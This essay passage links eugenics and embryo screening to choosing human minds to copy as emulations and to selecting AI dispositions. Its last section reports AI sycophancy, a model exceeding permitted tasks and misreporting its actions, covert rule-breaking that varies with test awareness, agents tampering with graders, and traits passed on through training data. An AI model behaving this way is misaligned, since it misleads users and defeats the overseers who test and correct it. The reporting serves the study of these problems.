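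The predictions are also worse for much of the world's population. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that scores work best in populations like the one researchers studied, and most participants in such research have had European ancestry. Herasight reports that its score's effect was 66 per cent as strong in African American children as in European American ones, and 59 per cent as strong in East Asian Americans, of whom it tested only 136. At those rates, a gain of seven points would be about four and a half points for African Americans and four for East Asian Americans.

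Choosing an embryo for one trait can change others. The Infinitesimal calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4 times. Herasight found that its own intelligence score had mostly favourable associations with other traits, but it tested most of the psychological associations by comparing children from different families, so differences in home life may have contributed to the results.

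### Doctors, the law and prices

In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and said doctors should not yet use it clinically. The European Society of Human Genetics had already called it unproven and unethical. These doubts also apply to disease scores. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores published in September 2026, found that the differences between embryos were usually modest and did not support using it on its own in everyday care.

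American law leaves the decision to clinics and their patients. Live Science (2026) points out that there is no agreement on how accurate a score must be before companies can sell it for choosing embryos. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in law, chiefly to avoid serious inherited conditions or to find abnormalities that could prevent a live birth. They may not select for intelligence or height, or choose a child's sex for social reasons. They also may not prefer an embryo with a known serious abnormality to one without it, so a deaf couple may not pass over unaffected embryos in order to have a deaf child. The British state is therefore not neutral in Agar's sense. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients had got around the ban by using data protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data and sending it abroad for scoring.

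Among the American companies WYSU (2026) describes, Orchid calculates only health risks, Herasight adds height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus adds traits such as eye colour, acne and left-handedness. Nucleus's test costs $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. A customer interviewed in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid about $10,000, and another CBS News report describes a Nucleus programme costing $30,000.

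### What parents choose and who profits

This market has no sterilization court or officials who decide which families are fit. Parents who dislike a company's idea of a good child can ignore it, and a company's bad score harms fewer people than a bad law would. Sadeghi told CBS News that the best baby is "different for different parents". *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, a podcast, says that most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If so, their choices will converge less than Sparrow expected, at least for now.

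Parents still choose from a list that companies draw up from the traits researchers happen to have measured in large numbers of people. A couple who want a thoughtful child cannot buy a score for thoughtfulness, only a prediction of how she would do on a few minutes of verbal and numerical questions. They may then give that prediction more weight than they would otherwise have given intelligence. Clients of the Repository for Germinal Choice, by comparison, had a description of a whole person to consider.

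The companies use much better genetics than Davenport did, since they treat intelligence as influenced by very many genes, but their advertising is less careful. Nucleus told subway passengers that "IQ is 50% genetic", which is a claim about heritability. Many passengers probably took it to mean that parents could control half of a child's intelligence. Disease scores can also mislead. Cohn and colleagues quote a warning that a company might advertise a "50% risk reduction" for a disease that affects one person in 200, when the risk would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point.

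Nobody forces these parents to buy anything, but pressure can come from outside the state. A fertility doctor who offers Nucleus's test told CBS News that most patients who learn about it want it. If nearly everyone uses it, declining may start to look like neglect. Women bear most of the physical burden, because couples who could conceive without help would need IVF to use the scores. Cohn and colleagues report concerns that there are too few genetic counsellors to explain the results, and according to Scientific American, Nucleus made counselling optional.

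Political capture takes a commercial form here, because a company earns more if parents believe that small differences between embryos matter. Cohn and colleagues cite a paper that defends the medical value of screening. Its authors worked for, or owned shares in, a company that sells screening. The podcast calls Herasight the company of Jonathan Anomaly, one of the philosophers who defended eugenics in 2021. He now has a financial interest in the success of his arguments, though this doesn't make them wrong. Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* reports that the behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls such firms "new eugenics companies". Sadeghi rejects the label and says his aim is to reduce disease.

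Competition provides one check that Davenport did not face, since rivals gain by exposing each other's mistakes. Herasight publicly challenged its competitors when it entered the market. But it keeps the details of its intelligence score secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and check its accuracy.

### Height as a positional good

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it than other people. MeteoWeb reports that Nucleus's height score predicts 43 per cent of the variation within families. If that figure can be used in the formula the same way as the IQ figure, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would make a son about five centimetres taller on average. He might gain some status, but only because other boys were shorter. If every family did the same, the boys would all be taller but, on average, would stand out no more than before.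 The families could all end up worse off, because they would have paid for the tests for no average gain in status. Each could still be choosing sensibly, since a couple who stopped would expect a son five centimetres shorter than his classmates.

Only part of the value of intelligence is positional, meaning that it depends on being more intelligent than other people. A more able surgeon is better for her patients however able other surgeons are, but a selective university has the same number of places even if every applicant becomes cleverer. Defenders of selection for intelligence can reasonably claim benefits like the surgeon's, but a company that advertises an advantage over other children is selling a positional benefit.

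The size of that advantage determines how much selection would widen the gap between rich and poor. Even on Nucleus's figures, a couple who paid for a second round of IVF to choose from ten embryos instead of five would gain less than two IQ points. Studies suggest that an extra year of schooling, which a government can provide to everyone, raises IQ by one to five points. About one American baby in forty is born through IVF. If all those parents had chosen the best of five embryos, the average IQ of the country's newborns would rise by little more than a tenth of a point.

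## Choosing which human minds to copy

Parents who screen embryos choose among children they might have had anyway, and they learn only years later how the chosen child turns out. With brain emulation, someone could choose an adult whose abilities they had already observed and run as many copies as they could pay for.

Nobody can yet copy the mind of any animal that has a complex brain. In 2024 scientists published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male's whole central nervous system. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that it has over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, half a million times as many.

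A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they share, but not how strong each contact is or how learning changes it, as the Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant explains. One model of the fly brain works around this by giving every neuron the same firing threshold. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model based on that work to a virtual body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined a later wave of virtual flies that play video games and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". One of these flies had practised only a single track and made little use of visual input. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who led a 2025 review of the field still expects a human emulation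 "in the next few decades".

### How a few people could fill most jobs

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out in *If Uploads Come First* what cheap copying of minds would do to wages. He assumed that scientists would learn to model brain cells before they understood how the cells produce thought. They could then move a mind onto a computer as programmers move old software to a new machine, without knowing how it works. He also assumed that human-level AI would come later, so human labour would keep its value. This second assumption now looks doubtful because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, and emulations may arrive in a world with little need for their work.

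Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. A few such lawyers would bring down wages in the whole profession, as long as they didn't collude. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of whoever was willing to work for the least.

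Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

Hanson (2016) develops the idea in his book *The Age of Em*, where he calls an emulation an "em". He expects that once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, most wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He told Gizmodo that training would add little to a wage, because all the trained copies would share its cost. A million copies of a surgeon, for example, would split the cost of ten years of training.

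Copies of the thousand most suitable people would do most of the work, though Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* says the number could be as low as a few hundred. At any moment, most copies would be what Hanson calls spurs, which are started for a task of a few hours and then ended or retired to a much slower speed.

The result depends on competitive markets and light regulation. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson also assumes that enough ems agree to copy themselves and that they don't organize to keep wages up. The interviewer in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* (Fitch) notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan listed ten objections on Econlib (2016), including that zoning laws, scarce resources and other bottlenecks would prevent the economy from doubling every month. Caplan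 is probably right about growth, but slower growth would not stop a few templates from taking most of the jobs, because that requires only cheap copying.

### Copies selected for loyalty

Hanson's lawyer still looks after her own interests, but Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

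Shulman argues that because people do their best work for only part of the day, an employer could save a worker's state when she was most alert, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply output several times. Copies who wanted to go on living would resist, unlike those who saw deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let copies willing to be deleted outbid the others for hardware.

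The same technique could produce loyal officials. Testers could put copies of one person through staged temptations to find out where her loyalties lay, then replace each working copy before experience changed its values. A government could staff its army and police this way, with perhaps one observer for every other resident. Shulman points out that these officials could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

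Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that organizations usually share values closely only on a small scale, because different jobs change people in different ways. A group that keeps returning to one saved person loses most of what its copies learn. He thought contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same gains, since copies could agree before they were created that their lives would end when their money ran out. His objection is good for jobs where learning matters but weaker for guards and censors, and a government that wanted obedience might accept some loss of skill.

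Caplan (2016) expected worse treatment than either of them. He argued that the humans who first controlled copying would pick docile templates, discover what a few dozen copies could do under threat of death, and then threaten all the others with pain unless they matched it. He believes that most ems would effectively be slaves, though he also doubts that they would be conscious, in which case they would not suffer. Peter McCluskey, one of his readers, objected that such fast workers would be hard to supervise. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, a worker inspected daily would experience about three years between inspections. Hanson answers that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. But if free workers earn only enough to keep running, freedom may not improve their lives much.

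### One round of choice

Selective breeding is slow because each child is a new mixture. Copying needs only one round of choice, which makes the choice matter more.

Suppose an employer tests a million people and copies the top scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, the top score will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. If the test correlates 0.5 with the merit the employer wants, the winner's expected merit is half that, about 2.4 standard deviations above average, and every copy would have the same merit as the winner. If the winner instead had a child with an average partner, and the heritability of merit were 0.5, the child's expected advantage would be only about 0.6 standard deviations. Galton found regression toward the mean between parents and children, but with copying it occurs only between the score and the merit.

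Copies also keep whatever else raised the score. With a correlation of 0.5, merit accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores. If all the rest came from one unrelated trait, such as a talent for pleasing examiners, the winner's expected level of that trait would be 4.2 standard deviations above average. The employer would have selected much harder for pleasing examiners than for merit. About 7,500 people in the original million would have more merit than the winner is expected to have. Some of the remaining variation might be luck on the day, which a second test would expose, but retesting would not remove the effect of a steady talent for tests.

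Mistaking the effects of schooling for inborn ability would do less damage in choosing minds to copy than it did in eugenics. Brigham made this mistake, and it made his predictions about immigrants' descendants worthless. The distinction hardly matters for predicting how copies will perform, because a copy remembers the template's schooling. It still matters for fairness, because a gifted person who went to a bad school would score poorly and be passed over, and with copying there may be no later generation in which to correct that.

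### If employers choose

In a market, employers and lenders would decide which minds to copy, and they would mostly want output per unit of hardware. Hanson expects them to choose able workaholics who love their jobs. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, with hardly any personal life, and argues that Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people would then fail. This is a serious difficulty for Hanson's method, because the more narrowly employers select, the less a social science based on ordinary people would apply to the copies.

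Employers would have much better evidence than Goddard or Laughlin had, because they could try out a few copies before ordering a million. Suppose trials raised the correlation with merit to 0.8. The winner's expected merit would then be 3.9 standard deviations, but the part of the score unrelated to merit would still be 2.9. Trials in an ordinary workplace also can't show what happens when the template's colleagues are copies of her. One very cautious doctor may be valuable in a hospital because bolder colleagues argue with her. If the whole staff were copies of her, probably nobody would notice when she was being too cautious.

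Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that making many copies from one scan would probably be cheaper than scanning many people, and that engineers would need to make the software efficient only once. Hanson concedes that large families of copies might do badly at creative work, but he thinks uniformity would help in fields like contract law, where the copies could build a shared reputation. Even if someone scanned a thousand people chosen at random, a trait found in one person in 10,000 would be missing from the group about nine times out of ten. Selecting people for productivity could make the group more uniform still.

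The successful templates would have good reason to protect their position. Hanson expects the thousand leading clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, to discriminate against rarer ones, and shifting coalitions of clans to spend heavily on lobbying. The people who ran positive eugenics tended to admire people like themselves, and clan members who did the hiring could find that some applicants were copies of the same person as they were.

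### If governments choose

A government could select for public service, but its officials would decide what counts as public service. They would probably value loyalty more than employers do, and might easily mistake loyalty to themselves for loyalty to the public.

Their evidence would also be weaker than it looked. Hanson expects ems to know that any unusual situation might be a simulated test, and to behave especially loyally when they suspect one. Shulman's staged temptations could therefore select people who are good at recognizing tests. A company that chose badly might lose business to a rival, but a government with a monopoly on force has no such competitor. If it later decided it had picked the wrong template for its police, it would need those same police to agree to stand down.

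Whoever staffed the first offices could keep them almost indefinitely. Davenport retired and Laughlin fell ill, but officials could restart a saved template at the same age whenever they liked. Elections might not prevent this. A party could gain a million votes by making a million copies if every copy had a vote, but if none did, the government could ignore most of the people doing its work. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would give the most power to the copies with the most expensive hardware.

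### What a template can agree to

According to the book's *Introduction*, most ems remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for, and are more grateful to exist than people are today. That memory has some moral weight, since no child can remember agreeing to be born. But it doesn't let a copy withdraw from the agreement. Courts today generally refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells herself into slavery, even if she signed it freely.

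The template's interests also differ from the copy's. In Hanson's example, the original lawyer keeps her spouse, job and possessions, while the copy starts from scratch, perhaps in debt. The template may feel sure she would accept such a life, but she signs without having lived it. Some early templates might not sign an agreement. Hanson suggested that many could be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains a company froze after death, because permission to dissect their brains might be easier to get. He advised such patients to give explicit permission in advance if they wanted to become uploads.

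If a state is making the copies, the person being copied might agree out of patriotism or because officials ordered it. A soldier can risk her own life for her country, but it is much less clear that she can enlist a million other people, even if they are copies of her who will remember volunteering.

The threat of deletion makes a copy's later agreement hard to trust. Priddy's patients had to accept sterilization to be released. A copy who must work or be deleted is in a worse position, because her employer can replace her with an earlier version who has not yet thought of refusing. An inspector would find only contented workers, because the employer would have deleted the others.

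Hanson says most ems would see the end of a spur as a decision not to remember an afternoon. Some people might sincerely feel that way, but copies who agreed in the morning could change their minds by evening. If an employer ended a million copies a day and only one in a thousand objected by then, it would end a thousand people a day against their will. Writing about AI systems in *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) compares deleting identical copies to shredding 999 of a thousand copies of *Hamlet*. The play survives, but a book has no experiences to lose. Hendrycks accepts that deletion becomes more serious as copies build up different memories, and working emulations would start doing so at once.

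### Copies who would not otherwise exist

Eugenic sterilization programs harmed the people they rejected. A company that declines to copy someone doesn't operate on her or prevent her from having children. The people in most danger are the copies it makes, who would never have existed without the company.

This raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An act seems to harm a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If she would not otherwise have existed, and her life is worth living, it is hard to say how creating her could have harmed her. Hanson's lawyer relies on this reasoning when she asks only whether a copy's life would be better than none. Gregory Kavka had shown in 1982 how uncomfortable this reasoning can be by imagining a couple who accept a slaveholder's money to conceive a child who will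 be his slave. The child would not exist without the deal and may be glad to be alive, but almost everyone thinks the couple act wrongly.

Parfit proposed that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. On this view, a company that could make the same number of copies and give them better lives should do so, even if those copies would be different people. The principle works for a choice between two templates but helps less when better treatment would mean making fewer copies. Seana Shiffrin argues that imposing a life with serious burdens on someone who never agreed to them can wrong her even if she is glad to be alive. She acknowledges that her argument also raises doubts about ordinary parenthood. David Boonin accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that creating such a person wrongs nobody.

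Whichever of them is right, the problem concerns only the decision to create a copy. Once the copy is running, threatening her with pain makes an existing person worse off. Her employer might answer that it would never have paid for her without the power to threaten her. Kavka's slaveholder could say the same, and few people would accept that he therefore had a right to the child.

A company would also struggle to rely on both the non-identity argument and the template's signature. If the copy is the same person as the template, the signature may bind her, but then she existed before the scan and can complain that her life has become worse. If she is a new person, she never signed. Philosophers disagree about which she is. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which just over a third of philosophers believed or leaned towards believing that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and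 builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies.

### What an uncopied person loses

If companies copied a thousand of the world's roughly eight billion people, they would choose about one in eight million, so being left out would carry none of the stigma of being called "feebleminded". But it could insult a whole group if nearly all the templates came from a few countries, or if none had a disability.

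Loss of income would be the most immediate harm. Hanson expects total wealth to rise so fast that people who own shares and property could live comfortably without wages. This is little help to the many people who own almost nothing and depend on wages. He recognized this problem in 1994 and advised people to diversify their savings and look for ways to sell part of their future wages. But people who are already poor would find that advice hard to follow.

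Property might not be safe either. Caplan points out that many generations of ems would pass in one human year. He calculates that if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40 per cent a year. This assumes that each generation's chance is independent, and a stable legal system could keep the risk far lower. Still, retired humans would depend on institutions that ems ran and could change within an afternoon of human time.

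It is less clear that anyone has a claim to a share of the future population. People who have no children today don't usually think that large families have taken anything from them. But copies of a few people could acquire most of a country's jobs and votes in a year or two, which large families rarely do. Hanson told people who did not want many copies of themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". Most people would probably mind losing influence more than lacking copies, and a fair political system could limit that loss without copying anyone else.

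### Limits on copying

Hanson thought governments should tax copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who lost their wages. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also argued that delay would increase inequality, because cheaper computers would give the first few templates a bigger lead. He may be right about the technology, but delay would also give legislatures time to decide what rights copies should have before anyone could use a million copies to lobby them.

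A cap on the number of copies per template would protect variety more directly, but it would be hard to enforce. Hanson thinks that controlling copying would take strong global coordination and close surveillance, and Shulman expects countries with strict rules to fall behind countries without them. Shulman's remedies are a worldwide authority and great care in choosing the first templates. But the authority would need police, and a loyal group of copies would be an obvious source.

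The safeguards meant to protect Carrie Buck failed because the people running them were too close to one another. A tribunal of copies could have the same weakness, only worse, if the judge, the guardian and the lawyer all came from one template. Shulman's proposal for treaty inspections avoids this by having each side contribute its own copies to joint teams, where any member could raise the alarm. Rivals have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, unlike the friends who handled Buck's case. A law could likewise require that someone from a different template represent any copy facing deletion.

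Compensation would come too late for most copies. Most schemes to compensate sterilized people paid only those who were still alive, and a copy who lives for an afternoon will not be alive to claim anything unless someone stores her. Hanson estimates that emulated minds could afford to archive themselves every five minutes of their experience, so a government could require companies to store each copy instead of deleting her. She could testify later, or resume her life if a court found that she should have had the choice. The archive would also need strong protection, since anyone who stole it could run her again without her consent.

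## Choosing which AI dispositions to deploy

AI companies already run one model for millions of people at a time, although nobody can scan a human worker and run a million copies of her. Every conversation with that model uses the same weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, so a change in its disposition can reach all its users within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit them all.

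### What developers select for

Developers begin by writing down the behaviour they want. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good responses. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The balance between these signals shapes the model's disposition. Before a release, staff run standard tests, talk to the model and try it on a small number of users.

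In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, passed this process but made the model flatter users. The updated model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The Model Spec discouraged flattery, but no release test checked for it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. It had used popularity to judge quality, much as Galton used reputation to judge ability.

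Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that the company had deployed a model so different from the one its own document described. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch if testers' impressions are poor, even when users' ratings are good.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 16 models followed developers' rules for model behaviour, using 2,360 prompts aimed at particular rules. In the main comparison, each company's model judged its own answers. Anthropic's model satisfied its developer's rules 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. These figures don't show how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers. Google's score also depends on rules from 2022 for an earlier chatbot. Some failures were the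 fault of the rule itself. OpenAI's document told models to give only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked down models that explained how to perform CPR.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less inclined than earlier ones to give up on difficult work, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Galton thought breeders had never bred dogs for general intelligence because very clever dogs made poor servants. AI developers want both cleverness and obedience in one model,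 and Astra suggests that the two can still conflict.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months later.

### What users select for

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which probably meant several hundred thousand people. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. OpenAI denied responsibility in the first of these cases.

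The protesters' views deserve some weight, since they knew better than OpenAI what the model did for them. But people can like a disposition that is bad for them. In experiments published in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with flattering and less flattering models. Participants rated the flattering model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again, although those answers left them more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. A company that follows its customers' ratings could therefore select for a harmful trait without anyone intending it.

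### What governments select for

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order, on preventing "woke AI", cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in images. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to write the two principles into their contracts. Few people would object to truth-seeking, but neutrality is harder to specify. The order itself is not very neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma.

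The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned what a model may refuse to do. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in government work.

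Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A California judge called one designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). That ruling left the military free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

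Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, says the court gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates. It says the court also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. Nearly every software supplier can change its product with an update, so the argument could apply far beyond Anthropic, though an army does need to know that its software will work during a war. In October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

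China regulates what any public chatbot may say, regardless of who buys it. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Developers must also show that the model refuses nearly all of one list of forbidden questions and answers nearly all of a second list. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so developers can't pass by blocking whole subjects. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

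An American who dislikes the government's preferred model can use another one, at least while developers are willing to build separate versions for the government, as Anthropic does with ClaudeGov. A Chinese user has much less choice, because China's rules apply to every AI service offered to the public.

### Whether the tests measure the trait

In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. They looked for construct validity, which is evidence that a test measures the trait it claims to measure. Many benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of that trait, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. A model that refused every request, for example, would get full marks on a harmlessness benchmark that counts refusals. American testers were just as careless when they used Binet's school examination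 to judge adults' heredity.

AI testers have a further problem because a model may recognize a test. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later models may well do better.

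There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. Also in 2025, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be facing a test. Covert behaviour fell when the researchers altered the model's written reasoning to strengthen that suspicion, and rose when they removed it. The training probably produced some real improvement, but the model would break rules covertly more than 0.4 per cent of the time if it thought nobody was checking.

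Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes the UK AI Security Institute's trials of GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor, with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. It completed simulated attacks on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, and in some tests it kept attacking after explicit instructions about what was out of bounds. The Institute noted that awareness of the simulation may have influenced some of this behaviour. A model that treats a test as a game might attack more readily than it would in earnest, but this one still disregarded clear instructions.

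### Traits that pass between models

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that this can pass on a trait even when the text is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked that copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Training on lists from a model without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

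The researchers then used a teacher that gave hostile and harmful answers because of earlier training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave such answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

The transfer generally failed when teacher and student had started from different weights. The researchers proved mathematically that if the two start from the same weights, one small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. This effect is therefore less of a risk when a developer trains a new model on text from an unrelated one, although the new model can still copy faults that are visible in the text.

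Early eugenicists imagined hidden carriers wherever their theory needed them. AI models can in fact pass on dispositions invisibly, when one model is trained on text another wrote, and reading that text will not reveal it. But a developer can record exactly which model wrote each piece of text, which gives a far more reliable pedigree than Davenport's field workers collected.

### Many copies and few temperaments

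Users who switch to a rival company's model may get very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues put open-ended questions to more than 70 models. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared it to either a river or a weaver. The average similarity between different models' answers was between about 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 means identical. That score is hard to interpret on its own, since any two answers to the same question share a subject, and many people also compare time to a river. But 25 groups of human writers would surely have come up with more than two ideas.

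It matters more that models make the same mistakes than that they use the same metaphors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, much more often than by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

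Shared errors weaken any system in which one model checks another. If three independent reviewers each miss a tenth of the dangerous requests, all three will miss the same request only one time in a thousand, whereas three copies with the same blind spot would still miss one in ten. Using models from different companies would help, but less than if their errors were fully independent.

### What competition rewards

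Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Models vary, developers keep and copy the features that succeed, and some models spread much more widely than others. He expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that take over human work, deceive people and gain power, even if nobody wanted those traits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, also lists selection pressures as a cause of risk. It warns that testing agents one at a time can miss failures that appear only in groups, such as pricing programs that settle on high prices without explicit agreement.

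In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a less gloomy result from a mathematical model. They point out that AI systems sharing the same weights and computers can all fail at once, and may then need people to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, competition can favour helpfulness even though helping uses up resources. This advantage disappears if people are bad at judging which systems have helped, or if the systems no longer need people. Penalties work only within a range, because weak ones don't deter bad behaviour and very strong ones make faking compliance or escaping control more advantageous.

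The theory depends heavily on how well people judge AI behaviour, and recent evidence on this is discouraging. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Unlike natural selection, a developer can foresee a bad result and give up a sale to avoid it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI still had to release something to keep its customers, and Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried, though it shows how little time a careful company may feel it has.

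Davenport's donors were few, and most asked for little in return. AI developers depend on investors who want growth and on governments that can ruin a supplier. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to make its model pleasant to return to, and one that sells to an army has a reason to make its model refuse fewer requests. These customers don't have to tell the company what to believe, because it can see what sells. The clearest protection against this pressure is that customers want different things, but it works only while developers can disappoint some of them and stay in business.

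### Where the comparison breaks

Eugenicists could only choose among people who already existed, while developers can train a model out of a bad habit, which makes a wrong choice much easier to correct. But training is also a form of selection, applied one answer at a time, so a badly chosen reward does the same damage faster. Training can also have side effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming.

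A state could have left reproduction to families, but a developer cannot release a model with no disposition, because even a bland, neutral manner is a choice. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to choosing dispositions at all, but it doesn't justify choosing one disposition for everybody. Developers can let users pick from several preset personalities, as OpenAI now does. They can also keep an old model running instead of releasing a new one.

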